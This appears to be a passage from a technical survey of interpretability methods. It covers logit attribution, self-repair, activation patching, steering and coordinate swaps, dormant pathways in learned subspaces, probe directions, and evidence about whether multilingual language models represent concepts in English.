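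Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 does not directly contribute to these predictions. Whether that is right depends on what replaces the head's output. Setting the output to zero, with everything else held fixed, changes the logit difference by exactly the attributed amount, so there is a direct effect. Replacing it with the head's output on another text leaves almost no direct effect, because c_j′·w is nearly the same as c_j·w. The attribution is arithmetically correct, but it is misleading as evidence that the head extracted something from the prompt.

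### Erasure and self-repair in larger models

The GELU-4L result concerns one head in a tiny model, but later work found something similar on a much larger scale. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the angle between the vectors that neighbouring layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer's vector tended to point partly opposite to the previous layer's. The cosine similarity averaged about −0.2, whereas unrelated vectors would give roughly zero. The pattern was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers, and it was absent from GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models.

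A negative similarity could arise because both layers respond to something earlier. To test this, Patrawala and colleagues scaled one layer's output up and down, and the next layer's opposition changed almost in proportion. The next layer reversed some directions almost completely and reinforced others. A projection of a middle layer's output therefore mixes material that will last with material that will be gone one layer later, without showing which is which.

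Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that erasure also explains most of what earlier studies took for repair. They asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each that carried more than half of the verdict. They moved these neurons' activations in steps from the value for a true statement to the value for a matching false one, or the reverse, instead of deleting the neurons. A backup that responds only to a failure should stay flat at first and then switch on, whereas a component that always opposes the signal should change linearly.

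Ahmad and colleagues tested 81 later directions, most of which changed in proportion to the signal. For 68 the slope was reliably different from zero, and 52 of those opposed the signal. Lines fitted to three settings also predicted the settings in between fairly well. In the GPT-2 small circuit for "Mary" and "John", seven of the ten heads they could test also responded proportionally, and all seven opposed the signal. On this account, the case in the table's backup row is rare and the one in its erasure row is common. The evidence favours a gradual response over a sudden switch, though Ahmad and colleagues note that other smooth curves might fit as well. They also attribute at most 4.5% of the response to normalisation. This doesn't necessarily contradict Rushing and Nanda's 30%, because swapping a signal for its opposite may not shrink the residual stream as deleting it does.

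Ahmad and colleagues had selected the 81 directions by projecting the model's weights onto the vocabulary and keeping those whose top or bottom tokens concerned truth or falsity. In the normal run, many of these directions had no effect on the verdict or worked against it. The projection correctly showed which words the directions promote, but not their role in the answer.

The amount of repair also depends on model size. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja et al., 2026) returned to the "Mary" and "John" task with six Pythia models, removing heads from each whose attributions added up to 0.5 logits. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, recovered the entire loss and ended about 0.05 logits above its starting point. In the largest, with 12 billion parameters, about 0.38 logits stayed lost, roughly three-quarters of the loss that the attributions predicted.

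Much of the difference came from heads that suppress the name the model is about to output. They normally reduced the correct name's lead by 1.1 logits in the small model but only 0.2 in the large one, so there was less suppression to remove. Other heads still compensated in the 12-billion-parameter model, where the damage grew by about 0.30 logits when Gupta and colleagues stopped the most responsive ones from adjusting. These results come from one task with templated sentences, so ablations and attributions may not agree in all large models.

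### What direct logit attribution is good for

An attribution supports the claim that a component contributed a certain amount to a token's final logit in a particular run, given what all the other components contributed. This makes it useful for finding the last step of a computation. For that reason, *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) uses it instead of activation patching to find heads that resolve a conflict between the examples in a prompt. Patching an earlier head that only detects the conflict would remove the conflict, so that head would wrongly appear to resolve it.

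High attribution is also a reasonable guide to which components are worth testing. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) trained a model with GPT-2 small's architecture and removed the individual neurons and attention channels with the highest attributions. Removing 13 of them was typically enough to change the prediction, while removing 13 at random almost never did. But the target logit fell by only 42% to 50% of the sum of the attributions. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) found similarly mixed results in Chinchilla on multiple-choice questions. The direct effects of 45 heads and MLPs accounted for almost all of the model's performance, but the two with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects.

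Attribution is a poor way to decide which components belong to a circuit. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) studied transformers that fit equations to data and found that attribution selected larger circuits than patching did, and that any cut-off score was arbitrary. A component with a low score may also still matter, because its entire effect may pass through later layers.

Showing that a component is important requires measuring its total effect with an ablation or a patch, and showing that it responds to the prompt requires comparing its contribution across prompts. Janiak and colleagues recommend both checks, using prompts with different correct answers. The checks matter less for components near the end of the model, where fewer later layers remain to respond to a change in the component's output.

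## How do interventions test a reading, and when do they mislead?

Suppose a model is completing "The capital of the country that makes champagne is". At the last token, a lens ranks "France" first in the middle layers, and the model then outputs "Paris". Two explanations fit this reading equally well. The model could be identifying the country and then using it to retrieve the capital, or training could have given it a direct link from champagne to Paris, with "France" in the activation only because it tends to accompany both.

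Five interventions help to tell these explanations apart:

| Intervention | Result if the model uses "France" | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the "France" direction | "Paris" becomes less likely | Necessity: the answer depended on that direction |
| Add the "China" direction | "Beijing" | Sufficiency: that direction can drive the answer |
| Swap "France" and "China" | "Beijing" | Sufficiency, with the rest of the activation unchanged |
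| Patch from a prompt about tequila | "Mexico City" | Sufficiency of the whole activation, not of any word in it |
| Make the same patch, but hold "France" and "Mexico" at their original values | "Paris" | Mediation: the patch acts through those two directions |

All but the fourth need a direction for each word. The logit lens uses the word's row of W_U, and the Jacobian lens uses the word's row of W_U J_ℓ, where J_ℓ is the average derivative of the final residual stream with respect to layer ℓ. Below, v_F and v_C are the unit-length directions for "France" and "China".

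### Removing a direction

Removal subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

h′ = h − (h·v_F) v_F.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing*, ran a version of this test on the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J. Their prompts also required an unstated intermediate step. At the last token, the logit lens showed the intermediate result most strongly in layers 15 to 17 and the final answer most strongly in layers 21 to 24. They then edited the activation to reduce the intermediate result's logits to the minimum while changing the other logits as little as possible. This edit lowered the probability of the final answer when applied in layers 17 to 19. The same edit for an unrelated token had no significant effect in any layer.

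Comparing the effect with that of removing an unrelated token does not rule out overlap between the directions of related words as the cause. If h·v_F is 10 and the cosine between the "France" and "Paris" directions is 0.3, removing "France" also lowers the activation's score for "Paris" by 3. This can make the model less likely to answer "Paris" even if no later layer uses "France". The edit in GPT-J reduces this problem but can't eliminate it. A vocabulary has far more tokens than an activation has coordinates, so no edit can hold all the other logits exactly constant.

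If "Paris" stays just as likely, the model may still use "France" at another position, or later components may compensate for the loss, as in the self-repair experiments.

### Steering without putting words in the model's mouth

Steering adds a multiple of a word's direction to the hidden state, h′ = h + αv_C. Steering with "China" is more informative if the model outputs "Beijing" than if it outputs "China". In the latter case, the residual stream may simply have carried the added vector to the unembedding, which turned it back into the word.

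This happens easily. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) pushed the last token's activation in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model from Google, towards a chosen word, with each push as long as the activation itself. On questions about capitals, a push along the logit lens direction made the chosen word the top prediction for at least 90% of items from layer 7 onwards. The Jacobian lens direction did so only from layer 28. Random directions worked for at most 4% of items at any layer, so a random control does not expose the problem. The logit lens direction is special because of its link to the output.

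### Swapping two words

The coordinate swap in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* exchanges the amounts of two words in an activation:

h′ = h + V(σ(c) − c), where c = V⁺h.

V is the matrix with columns v_F and v_C, and V⁺ is its pseudoinverse. The two entries of c are the amounts of v_F and v_C whose sum comes closest to h, and σ swaps these entries. The part of h outside the plane of the two directions stays the same.

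The pseudoinverse matters because the directions overlap. Suppose v_F = (1, 0, 0), v_C = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and h = (4.6, 0.8, 2). The dot products of h with the two directions are 4.6 and 3.4, so the activation seems to contain almost as much "China" as "France". But h equals 4v_F + 1v_C + (0, 0, 2), so c = (4, 1), and 2.4 of the 3.4 for "China" comes from the overlap. Swapping the coefficients gives 1v_F + 4v_C + (0, 0, 2), or (3.4, 3.2, 2). This reverses the dot products to 3.4 and 4.6 and leaves the third coordinate at 2.

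The edit in this example is 3(v_C − v_F), where 3 is the difference between the two amounts. If the activation contains little "France", the swap changes almost nothing, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence.

Zahedi and colleagues use a simpler version that removes the old word's component and adds a multiple of that component along the new word's direction. In the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", replacing "Texas" with "California" on the token "Dallas" at layer 21, with a multiple of 4, changed the answer from "Austin" (92%) to "Sacramento" (89%).

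Getting "Beijing" after replacing "France" with "China" is more specific evidence than losing "Paris" after removing "France", since general damage to the model would rarely produce China's capital. The evidence is stronger if the same swap also changes the answers to other questions about France, such as its language or continent, to those for China. But a successful swap does not prove that the model needed "France". A model that went directly from champagne to Paris could also answer "Beijing" after the swap, because other prompts require it to get from "China" to "Beijing", and enough of the "China" direction could outweigh the direct link. Only removing "France" tests whether "Paris" depended on it in the original run.

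### Patching and holding a mediator

Patching the whole activation, as in the Eiffel Tower example, gives an upper limit on what a swap at the same place could achieve, though it cannot show which word mattered. When Zahedi and colleagues copied a country's activation from another prompt, Gemma gave the new country's capital 99% of the time, compared with 73% for the best Jacobian lens swap and 0% for a random edit of the same size.

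Patching one layer at a time also shows when the model uses the activation at a given position. Replacing the activation at "Russia" with one from a prompt about Japan changed the answer to "Tokyo" up to layer 21. From layer 22, the answer remained "Moscow" because later tokens already carried it.

The mediation test combines two interventions. The first patches an activation from the tequila prompt into an early layer. The second resets the amounts of the "France" and "Mexico" directions at every later layer and position to their values in the original run, while everything else is free to respond. If the patch alone gives "Mexico City" but the combination gives "Paris", the effect of the patch passes through those two directions. If the answer is "Mexico City" both times, the effect takes another route. The reset has to cover every place where the model could write the directions again,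 or part of the effect will bypass it.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports such a test for the part of a concept's representation that the Jacobian lens's word directions do not capture. Swapping this part changed some answers, but it changed far fewer when the relevant word directions stayed at their original values.

### Controls

Any change to an activation might damage the answer, so the usual control is an edit of the same size in a random direction. This control is easy to beat because a random edit barely affects whatever the later layers use. In the 2,560 dimensions of Gemma-3-4B-it, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.02 with any given direction.

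Removing a related but wrong concept is a stricter control. If removing an equal amount of "Germany" lowers the model's score for "Paris" as much as removing "France" does, the model may depend on something that European countries share, and the test has not isolated "France".

The third control addresses the overlap problem by swapping the answers, "Paris" and "Beijing", instead of the countries. If the country swap worked only because the "China" direction contains some "Beijing", both swaps should take effect at the same depth. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, swaps of the intermediate took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. This suggests that the model uses the intermediate before it has computed the answer.

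Trying every layer and reporting only the best one inflates the success rate. Zahedi and colleagues checked for this by choosing the layer using a random half of their items and scoring it on the other half. The rates changed by at most 5 percentage points.

### Activations the model never produces

An intervention shows how a model responds to an edited activation. If no prompt would produce anything like that activation, the response may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

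Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared two ways of corrupting a prompt before restoring activations from the intact run. One adds random noise to the embeddings of key tokens, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and the other replaces those tokens with similar ones, such as "The Colosseum". On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL with added noise, the effect of restoring activations peaked clearly around layer 16, which suggested that MLPs near that layer retrieve the fact. With replacement tokens, the peak was two to five times lower.

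The "Mary" and "John" task in GPT-2 small suggests a reason. On intact prompts, the Name Mover Heads give the correct name an average attention of 0.58. Replacing a name preserved this pattern but swapped the two names' roles, whereas adding noise split the heads' attention between the names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Zhang and Nanda then restored an earlier group of heads that directs the Name Movers' attention. This recovered all of the model's preference for the correct name after replacement but only about half of it after noise, apparently because the noise had disrupted the mechanism as well as removing the information.

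They call this evidence tentative and do not claim that results from noise are false. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, replacement gave a sharper peak than noise did. They still recommend replacement where possible, because its activations come from ordinary prompts.

Swaps and steering may produce activations that never occur with real text. After a swap of "France" and "China", for example, the activation still contains whatever the model computed about champagne. But swaps are often small edits. Those in Gemma moved the activation by only 1 to 5% of its length.

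### The metric and the replacement

The metric used to score an intervention can hide an effect. Zhang and Nanda used patching to look for the two heads in GPT-2 small that lower the correct name's logit. In one set of corrupted prompts, the correct name had a probability of 0.03, so restoring a head could reduce it by 0.03 at most, and one of the two heads did not stand out when measured by probability. When three unrelated names replaced the originals, the probability was 0.0005 and neither head stood out, but both still did when measured by the logit difference between the two original names.

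Another advantage of the logit difference is that it is unaffected by components that raise both candidates equally. For the champagne prompt, a component that merely promotes capital cities would not change the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Beijing".

Results also depend on what the second prompt changes. When Zhang and Nanda altered only the second "John", patching missed most of the Name Movers. When they altered the first "John" and "Mary" instead, almost every version of the method found all three. Similarly, replacing "champagne" with "tequila" changes the country but keeps the question, so patching can test whether the model uses "France". Replacing "capital" with "currency" would not allow this test, because both runs would involve "France".

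Patching several layers at once can also mislead. In GPT-2 XL, the peak effect of patching a window of adjacent MLPs was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the effects of patching each one separately. A result from such a window therefore applies to the group as a whole and can't be assigned to the layer at its centre.

### Dormant pathways

To patch a single concept, researchers sometimes learn a direction for it. In distributed alignment search (DAS), gradient descent looks for a direction v such that copying only the component along v produces the output that the other prompt calls for:

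h′ = h + (v·h_source − v·h) v.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that such a patch can succeed by activating a pathway the model does not normally use. Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third plus twice the second. The output is therefore x, and it comes entirely from the third value. The first value has no effect on the output, and the second would affect it but is always zero.

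Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This is the correct output for an input of 5, although the third value has not changed. The patch takes the difference between the inputs from the first value, which is causally disconnected, and writes it into the second, which is dormant.

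Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the "Mary" and "John" task. They learned a direction for the order of the two names inside the layer-8 MLP, which earlier work had found to play no significant part in the task. The MLP's output matrix maps 3,072 hidden values to 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space consist of disconnected directions, which have no effect on the output. For comparison, they learned a second direction in the residual stream after the same layer. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. Figures above 100% mean that the preference reversed on average.

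| What the patch copied | Inside the layer-8 MLP | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual stream direction passes both checks, and the MLP direction fails both. For the residual stream, "disconnected" means not used by three Name Movers to compute where they attend. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random matrices and still found a direction with a strong effect.

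Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion" and regard these directions as discoveries about distributed representations. They apply the disconnected-part check to the third hidden value of the small network, which Makelov and colleagues consider correct. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), is the sum of a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and an effective part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the effective part alone moves the output only from 1 to 1.8, so the correct direction would fail the check.

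That figure depends on leaving the effective part at its length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length 1, and rescaling the effective part to that length gives hidden values of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of 5. Wu and colleagues expect this rescaling to strengthen their objection, but the correct direction now passes the check. The supposedly illusory direction passes too, because it has the same effective part after rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two directions artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden values would exchange their roles. Since the check cannot distinguish the directions here, settling the dispute requires evidence from real models.

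Wu and colleagues point out that the MLP patch changed the predicted name in only 4.2% of cases, in a model that gets 91.6% of the original sentences right. They read this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also criticise the measure, because the preference for the correct name can roughly halve without changing the prediction, as when that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components often contribute to one signal, and that three components with an effect this large would together change the prediction.

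They also report such directions for factual recall in GPT-2 XL, but they learned each direction from a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair, as Wu and colleagues note. This criticism does not apply to the names task, where the test sentences used new names and templates. Nothing in the exchange refutes the result with random weights either. If a direction works in an MLP that has learned nothing, its success in a trained MLP is not evidence of what that MLP has learned.

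More recent work attributes much of the problem to how DAS learns. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) proves that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output in the opposite direction. By this reasoning, if patching one direction has an effect of 46.7% and patching the whole MLP has an effect of −8%, patching the remainder would have an effect of about −55%.

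The usual training objective for DAS rewards larger effects without limit, which favours directions of this kind. In one film-review task, intervening on a learned direction just before the output moved Qwen2.5-0.5B's answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. They recommend comparing every learned effect with the effect of patching the whole activation.

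These problems are less likely to affect the swap of "France" and "China". Nobody trained the lens directions to maximise an effect, and the swap happens in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues found no direction that all later components ignore. But the "China" direction is probably dormant in a prompt about champagne, so a successful swap also needs a removal test.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

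Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether a fact is best edited in the layer where it seems to be stored, using 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly. They located each fact with causal tracing, the version of activation patching that corrupts the subject with noise, and edited it with ROME, which rewrites the output matrix of one MLP.

The size of the tracing effect did not predict where editing would work. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation with editing success was −0.13, and in most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

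Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than a further 3.2% of the variance. The lack of variation in ROME's scores, which averaged above 96% in every layer tested except the last, is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. They conclude that causal tracing shows where a run carries the information, which is a different question from where an edit can override it.

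Work on dormant pathways suggests how an edit could succeed in a layer that does not store the fact. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction in an MLP closely resembles the kind of weight change ROME makes, so ROME could create a new pathway in such a layer. They built approximate equivalents of ROME's edits in GPT-2 XL, and when they removed the disconnected part, the edits had almost no effect. In the champagne example, if steering at layer 20 yields "Beijing", then the answer can be changed at layer 20, but the model may have worked out the country somewhere else.

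### When nothing happens

If removing or swapping the "France" direction has no effect, either the model does not use the information or it uses a different direction. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) show in *Pretty Linear Liars* how easily the second can happen with trained probes.

They fitted two linear probes to recover people's birth years from the activations of Llama-2-7B, one using ordinary least squares and the other using ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights. They then ran the prompt "{name} was born in 19" for two people, copied the component along each probe's direction from one run into the other, and measured how closely the predicted decade matched that of the source. For comparison, they also trained a direction with DAS.

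| Direction | Error in recovering the year | Error after the patch | Angle to the DAS direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 84.7° |
| Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 0° |

The least-squares probe recovered the year best on the data used to fit it, but patching along its direction gave an error of 13.7, the same as doing nothing. The ridge direction shows that the model does use birth year at this layer, but someone who tested only the least-squares probe might conclude that it does not.

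The explanation lies in how a probe weights the activations' principal components, the uncorrelated directions along which they vary. For a component with variance s², the weight is

w = cov / (s² + λ/n),

where cov is the component's covariance with the birth year, λ is the ridge penalty and n is the number of examples. Least squares sets λ to zero. Consider a component that matters, with covariance 1 and variance 2, and a nearly constant one, with covariance 0.001 and variance 0.0001. Least squares gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the second dominates, although its tiny covariance may be an accident of sampling. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.48 and 0.01.

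Testing the least-squares probe on new people would have raised suspicion, because its error rose to 0.38, against 0.28 for the ridge probe. But this check does not always reveal an inert direction. Emneby and colleagues repeated the comparison on a small transformer trained on sequences from a simple random process, where they could calculate the correct output after any intervention. The least-squares probe predicted held-out data more than ten times as accurately as the ridge probe, yet its direction was still inert.

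The positive finding about ridge may not hold in other settings, because Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge penalty by its effect under intervention, studied one language model, and found that even the best direction removed only about half of the error. But one inert direction is clearly not enough to show that a model ignores a variable.

Lens directions do not come from a regression, so this distortion does not affect them, but they can also fail to capture what the model uses. On antonym questions in Gemma, swapping words along their Jacobian lens directions worked for only one of 100 pairs. Copying the whole activation worked 80% of the time, so the activation did contain what the model needed. Zahedi and colleagues suggest that averaging over contexts blurs words with many meanings, whereas a country's name means much the same thing everywhere.

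A failed swap is more informative when swaps of the same kind work elsewhere in the prompt. On questions like the one about Dallas, swapping the state or country on the city's token could redirect the answer 92 to 98% of the time. The same information was readable at the answer position, but edits showed that the model did not use it there. In GPT-J, by contrast, suppressing the intermediate at the last token lowered the answer's probability. Testing the champagne prompt only at the position where "France" appears most clearly would therefore be a mistake, because the model may have used it several tokens earlier.

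## Do multilingual models think in English?

In the middle layers of many language models, the logit lens shows English words even when the prompt and the answer are both in other languages. Later experiments support the view that different languages share much of the internal representation of a word's meaning, and that the lens tends to show this representation as words from the language that dominated training. This is a weaker claim than saying that the models translate the prompt into English, find the answer there and translate it back. Researchers still disagree about how English the shared part is.

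### English words in the middle layers

The debate started with Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?* They studied Llama-2, a family of Meta models whose training text was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese. To tell which language a reading belonged to, they needed prompts with one obvious next token that clearly came from one language. They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations, and built three kinds of prompt:

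- **Translation:** four French words with their Chinese translations, then "fleur", for which the model should supply 花 ("flower").
- **Repetition:** the same layout, but the model only has to copy a Chinese word.
- **Cloze:** a Chinese sentence with a missing word, such as one about something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens.

They made similar prompts in German, French and Russian, leaving out words that start with the same token as their English translation. At each layer, they applied the lens to the last token of the prompt and compared the probability of the correct word with that of its English equivalent. In the 80-layer model with 70 billion parameters, translation into Chinese went through three phases:

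| Layers | Entropy of the reading | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. If all 32,000 tokens were equally likely, it would be about 15 bits, so the early readings are close to uniform and both words have a probability near zero. Two to four equally likely tokens would give an entropy of 1 to 2 bits, so the middle readings are concentrated, and they give "flower" a higher probability than 花.

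The two smaller Llama-2 models and the cloze prompts gave the same pattern. On the repetition task, Chinese rose alongside English, while in the other languages English still came first. Wendler and colleagues suspect that tokenization contributes to this difference. Every Chinese word they used was a single token, compared with 55% of the French words and 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English may be weaker when a language has its own tokens.

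"Do Llamas Work in English?" interprets the middle layers of Llama-2 as working with concepts "biased toward English" rather than translating into English, so English is a pivot only in a semantic sense. The paper measures how closely an activation aligns with the rows of W_U as a whole, relative to how closely those rows align with one another. This figure stayed around 20% until layer 70 and then rose to 30%. Most of a middle-layer activation therefore lies in directions that barely affect the lens, and these directions could hold the context or the language to answer in.

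### Three explanations for one reading

At least three explanations would produce "flower" in the middle layers:

- **English pivot:** the model computes the English word, and later layers translate it.
- **Shared concept:** the model represents the concept in the same way for every language, and this representation happens to lie closest to the English word's row of W_U.
- **Output bias:** W_U favours English tokens in general, perhaps because they were so frequent in training.

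A small example shows why the lens can't separate the first two. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, one for the concept of a flower and one for answering in Chinese. The row for "flower" is (1, 0) and the row for 花 is (0.6, 0.8). A middle-layer activation of (4, 0) gives "flower" a logit of 4 and 花 a logit of 2.4, so "flower" has a probability of 83% if these are the only tokens. If later layers add 4 to the second coordinate, "flower" stays at 4 and 花 rises to 5.6, so 花 now has 83%. The top token switches from English to Chinese, although the model only added a language to a concept. Every number would be the same if the first coordinate stood for the English word instead of the concept.

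Output bias can't fully explain the result, because it doesn't explain why the leading word is "flower" and not some other English word. It could still help "flower" outrank 花 once the concept is present. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, found that the amount of English depends on the method. On the same activations, the logit lens gave more English than either the tuned lens or a method that ignores the vocabulary and identifies which language's activations a given activation most resembles.

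The tuned lens result is weak evidence against an English stage. The lens is trained to match the model's final output, so it would learn to turn an English intermediate state into Chinese. Wendler and colleagues avoided it for this reason. The resemblance method doesn't have that problem, although it may partly respond to differences in script or tokenization. Its results disagree with those of the logit lens, which suggests that some of the English the logit lens shows comes from reading activations through W_U.

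The leading language also depends on the model's training. In *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024) ran 1,000 passages of Chinese Wikipedia through Llama-3. From layer 17 until layer 31, the lens ranked the English translation of the next word above the Chinese word. In Baichuan-2, a mainly Chinese model, the lens showed Chinese words in the middle layers when the text was English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) similarly found mostly Japanese tokens from the early layers onwards when a Japanese reasoning model worked on a science question in English.

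All three explanations predict such reversals, since a mainly Chinese model could have a Chinese pivot, concepts close to Chinese words or a bias towards Chinese tokens. BLOOM is more informative because it has a more balanced mix of languages. The lens showed no dominant language in BLOOM's middle layers, where the top tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning. Yet in those layers, the activations for an English sentence and its Chinese translation were more alike than those for unrelated sentences. A model can therefore share representations between languages without any language appearing as a pivot.

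### Separating the language from the concept

To find out what the activations do, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, patched them between translation prompts. One prompt asked Llama-2 7B to translate the German for "book" into Italian, and the other asked it to translate the French for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the last token's activation from the first prompt into the second, one layer at a time. The most likely output depended on the layer:

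| Layer patched | Output |
|---|---|
| 0–11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12–16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17–31 | "book" in Italian |

Patching in layers 12 to 16 transfers the output language, Italian, but not the concept, "book". At these layers, the activation at the patched position already determines the output language, but the model has not yet moved the concept there from the word earlier in the prompt. The model can therefore combine one prompt's language with another prompt's concept. This pattern is an average over 200 pairs of prompts. The range of layers where only the language transfers was narrower in Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen 1.5, where the two kinds of information seem to arrive closer together.

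This result leaves open whether the concept has the same representation in every language. The model might instead represent the German word and the French word differently, and have a separate way of translating each into Chinese. Dumas and colleagues tested this by averaging. They took the activations for one concept from five prompts, with German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian as the input languages and five different output languages. They then put the average in place of the word to be translated in the French-to-Chinese prompt, from a chosen layer onwards. If each activation is the sum of a concept part and a language part, then

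average = concept + average of the five language parts,

and the concept survives intact. If each language has its own code for the concept, the average is a mixture of five codes, which the model should find hard to translate.

Averaging activations across languages gave the correct Chinese word a higher probability than using an activation from a single prompt. Averaging five prompts with the same pair of languages did not produce this improvement, so it came from combining languages and not just from smoothing out differences in context. Five other models, including Llama-2 70B and the multilingual Aya 23, also did better with the average across languages. Llama-2 7B could write a definition of the concept from such an average about as well as from an ordinary prompt.

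The result favours a shared concept over a separate code for each language. It does not rule out an English pivot, even though none of the translation prompts in the averaging test used English. If the model had converted all five words into a representation of the same English word, averaging them would work just as well. The test also used simple nouns that are easy to picture. Dumas and colleagues note that they did not study words tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

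### Steering with English

Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that the shared space is English-centred. They had four models write sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and used GPT-4o to check whether the logit lens readings had included an English equivalent of each word. For Mandarin, they found one for 71% of words in Gemma-2-27B, 69% in Mixtral-8x22B, 55% in Llama-3.1-70B and 41% in Aya-23-35B, which has the broadest language training of the four. Nouns and verbs often appeared in English first. In a French sentence about a boat on a lake, Llama's readings included "water", "lake" and "sun", but no English equivalents of the French articles.

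Schut and colleagues then steered the models towards topics such as animals. They computed each topic vector from sentences in one language, and added a second vector to keep the output in the intended language. They counted steering as successful if the new sentence contained the target word and remained coherent. Vectors from English sentences generally worked better than those from any other language, including the one the model was writing in. They reason that in a truly universal space, vectors from every language should work about equally well.

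Another possible reason for the advantage is that English sentences give a cleaner measurement of the same shared concept, because the models have seen far more English. Llama's tokenizer also splits the words in the experiment into an average of 1.39 tokens in English and 2.12 in German, so a German word is spread over more positions. The English vector would then steer better even if the concept itself were not English.

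The topic vectors from different languages were similar but not identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8. If five vectors have cosines of 0.8 with one another, their average has a cosine of 0.92 with each of them, so an average could work well even if every language had a somewhat different version of the concept. The averaging test by Dumas and colleagues is therefore much stronger evidence against unrelated codes than against slightly different ones.

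Wu and colleagues ran a similar steering experiment and drew the opposite conclusion. Their semantic hub hypothesis holds that a model represents inputs with the same meaning in similar ways, whatever their language or medium, and that the lens can partly decode this shared space into the dominant training language. They subtracted Llama-3's activation for "Bad" from its activation for "Good" and added the difference to the model's activations while it continued Spanish or Chinese text. This changed the sentiment about as effectively as vectors built from the Spanish or Chinese words for "good" and "bad". They took the vectors from a middle layer because a difference between rows of W_U might work only through the similarity between "Good" and "Bueno" in the output vocabulary.

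Wu and colleagues' arithmetic experiment is harder to explain as the added word leaking into the output. Given "4=1+", the model should continue with "3". They added a vector representing the change from "three" to "two", computed from sums written out in English. At the best strength, in more than 90% of such cases, the model wrote the smaller number and then "+1", which made the equation correct. So the English vector changed a value that the model then used in its calculation. As with other steering results, the model might not have used English number words without the added vector.

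### When does the language enter?

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, found a separate signal to answer in English in Gemma-3-4B. The model would not need this signal if the English readings came only from concepts lying close to English words. They looked for sentences that the model translates well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last token's activation from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they used an activation from a good run on an unrelated sentence. If that patch works equally well, its effect can't depend on the sentence's content.

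Patching at layer 16 made the model answer mostly in English when the good run was a translation into English and the bad one was not, and the unrelated activation worked just as well. With either activation, the output's overlap score with the correct English translation was 28.5, up from about 8 at layer 15. The activation's content made a difference only from layer 17. In a reading-comprehension task, patching with the right question's activation gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while accuracy with activations from other questions stayed near the 25% expected from guessing. The choice of a particular language other than English came later, at layer 24.

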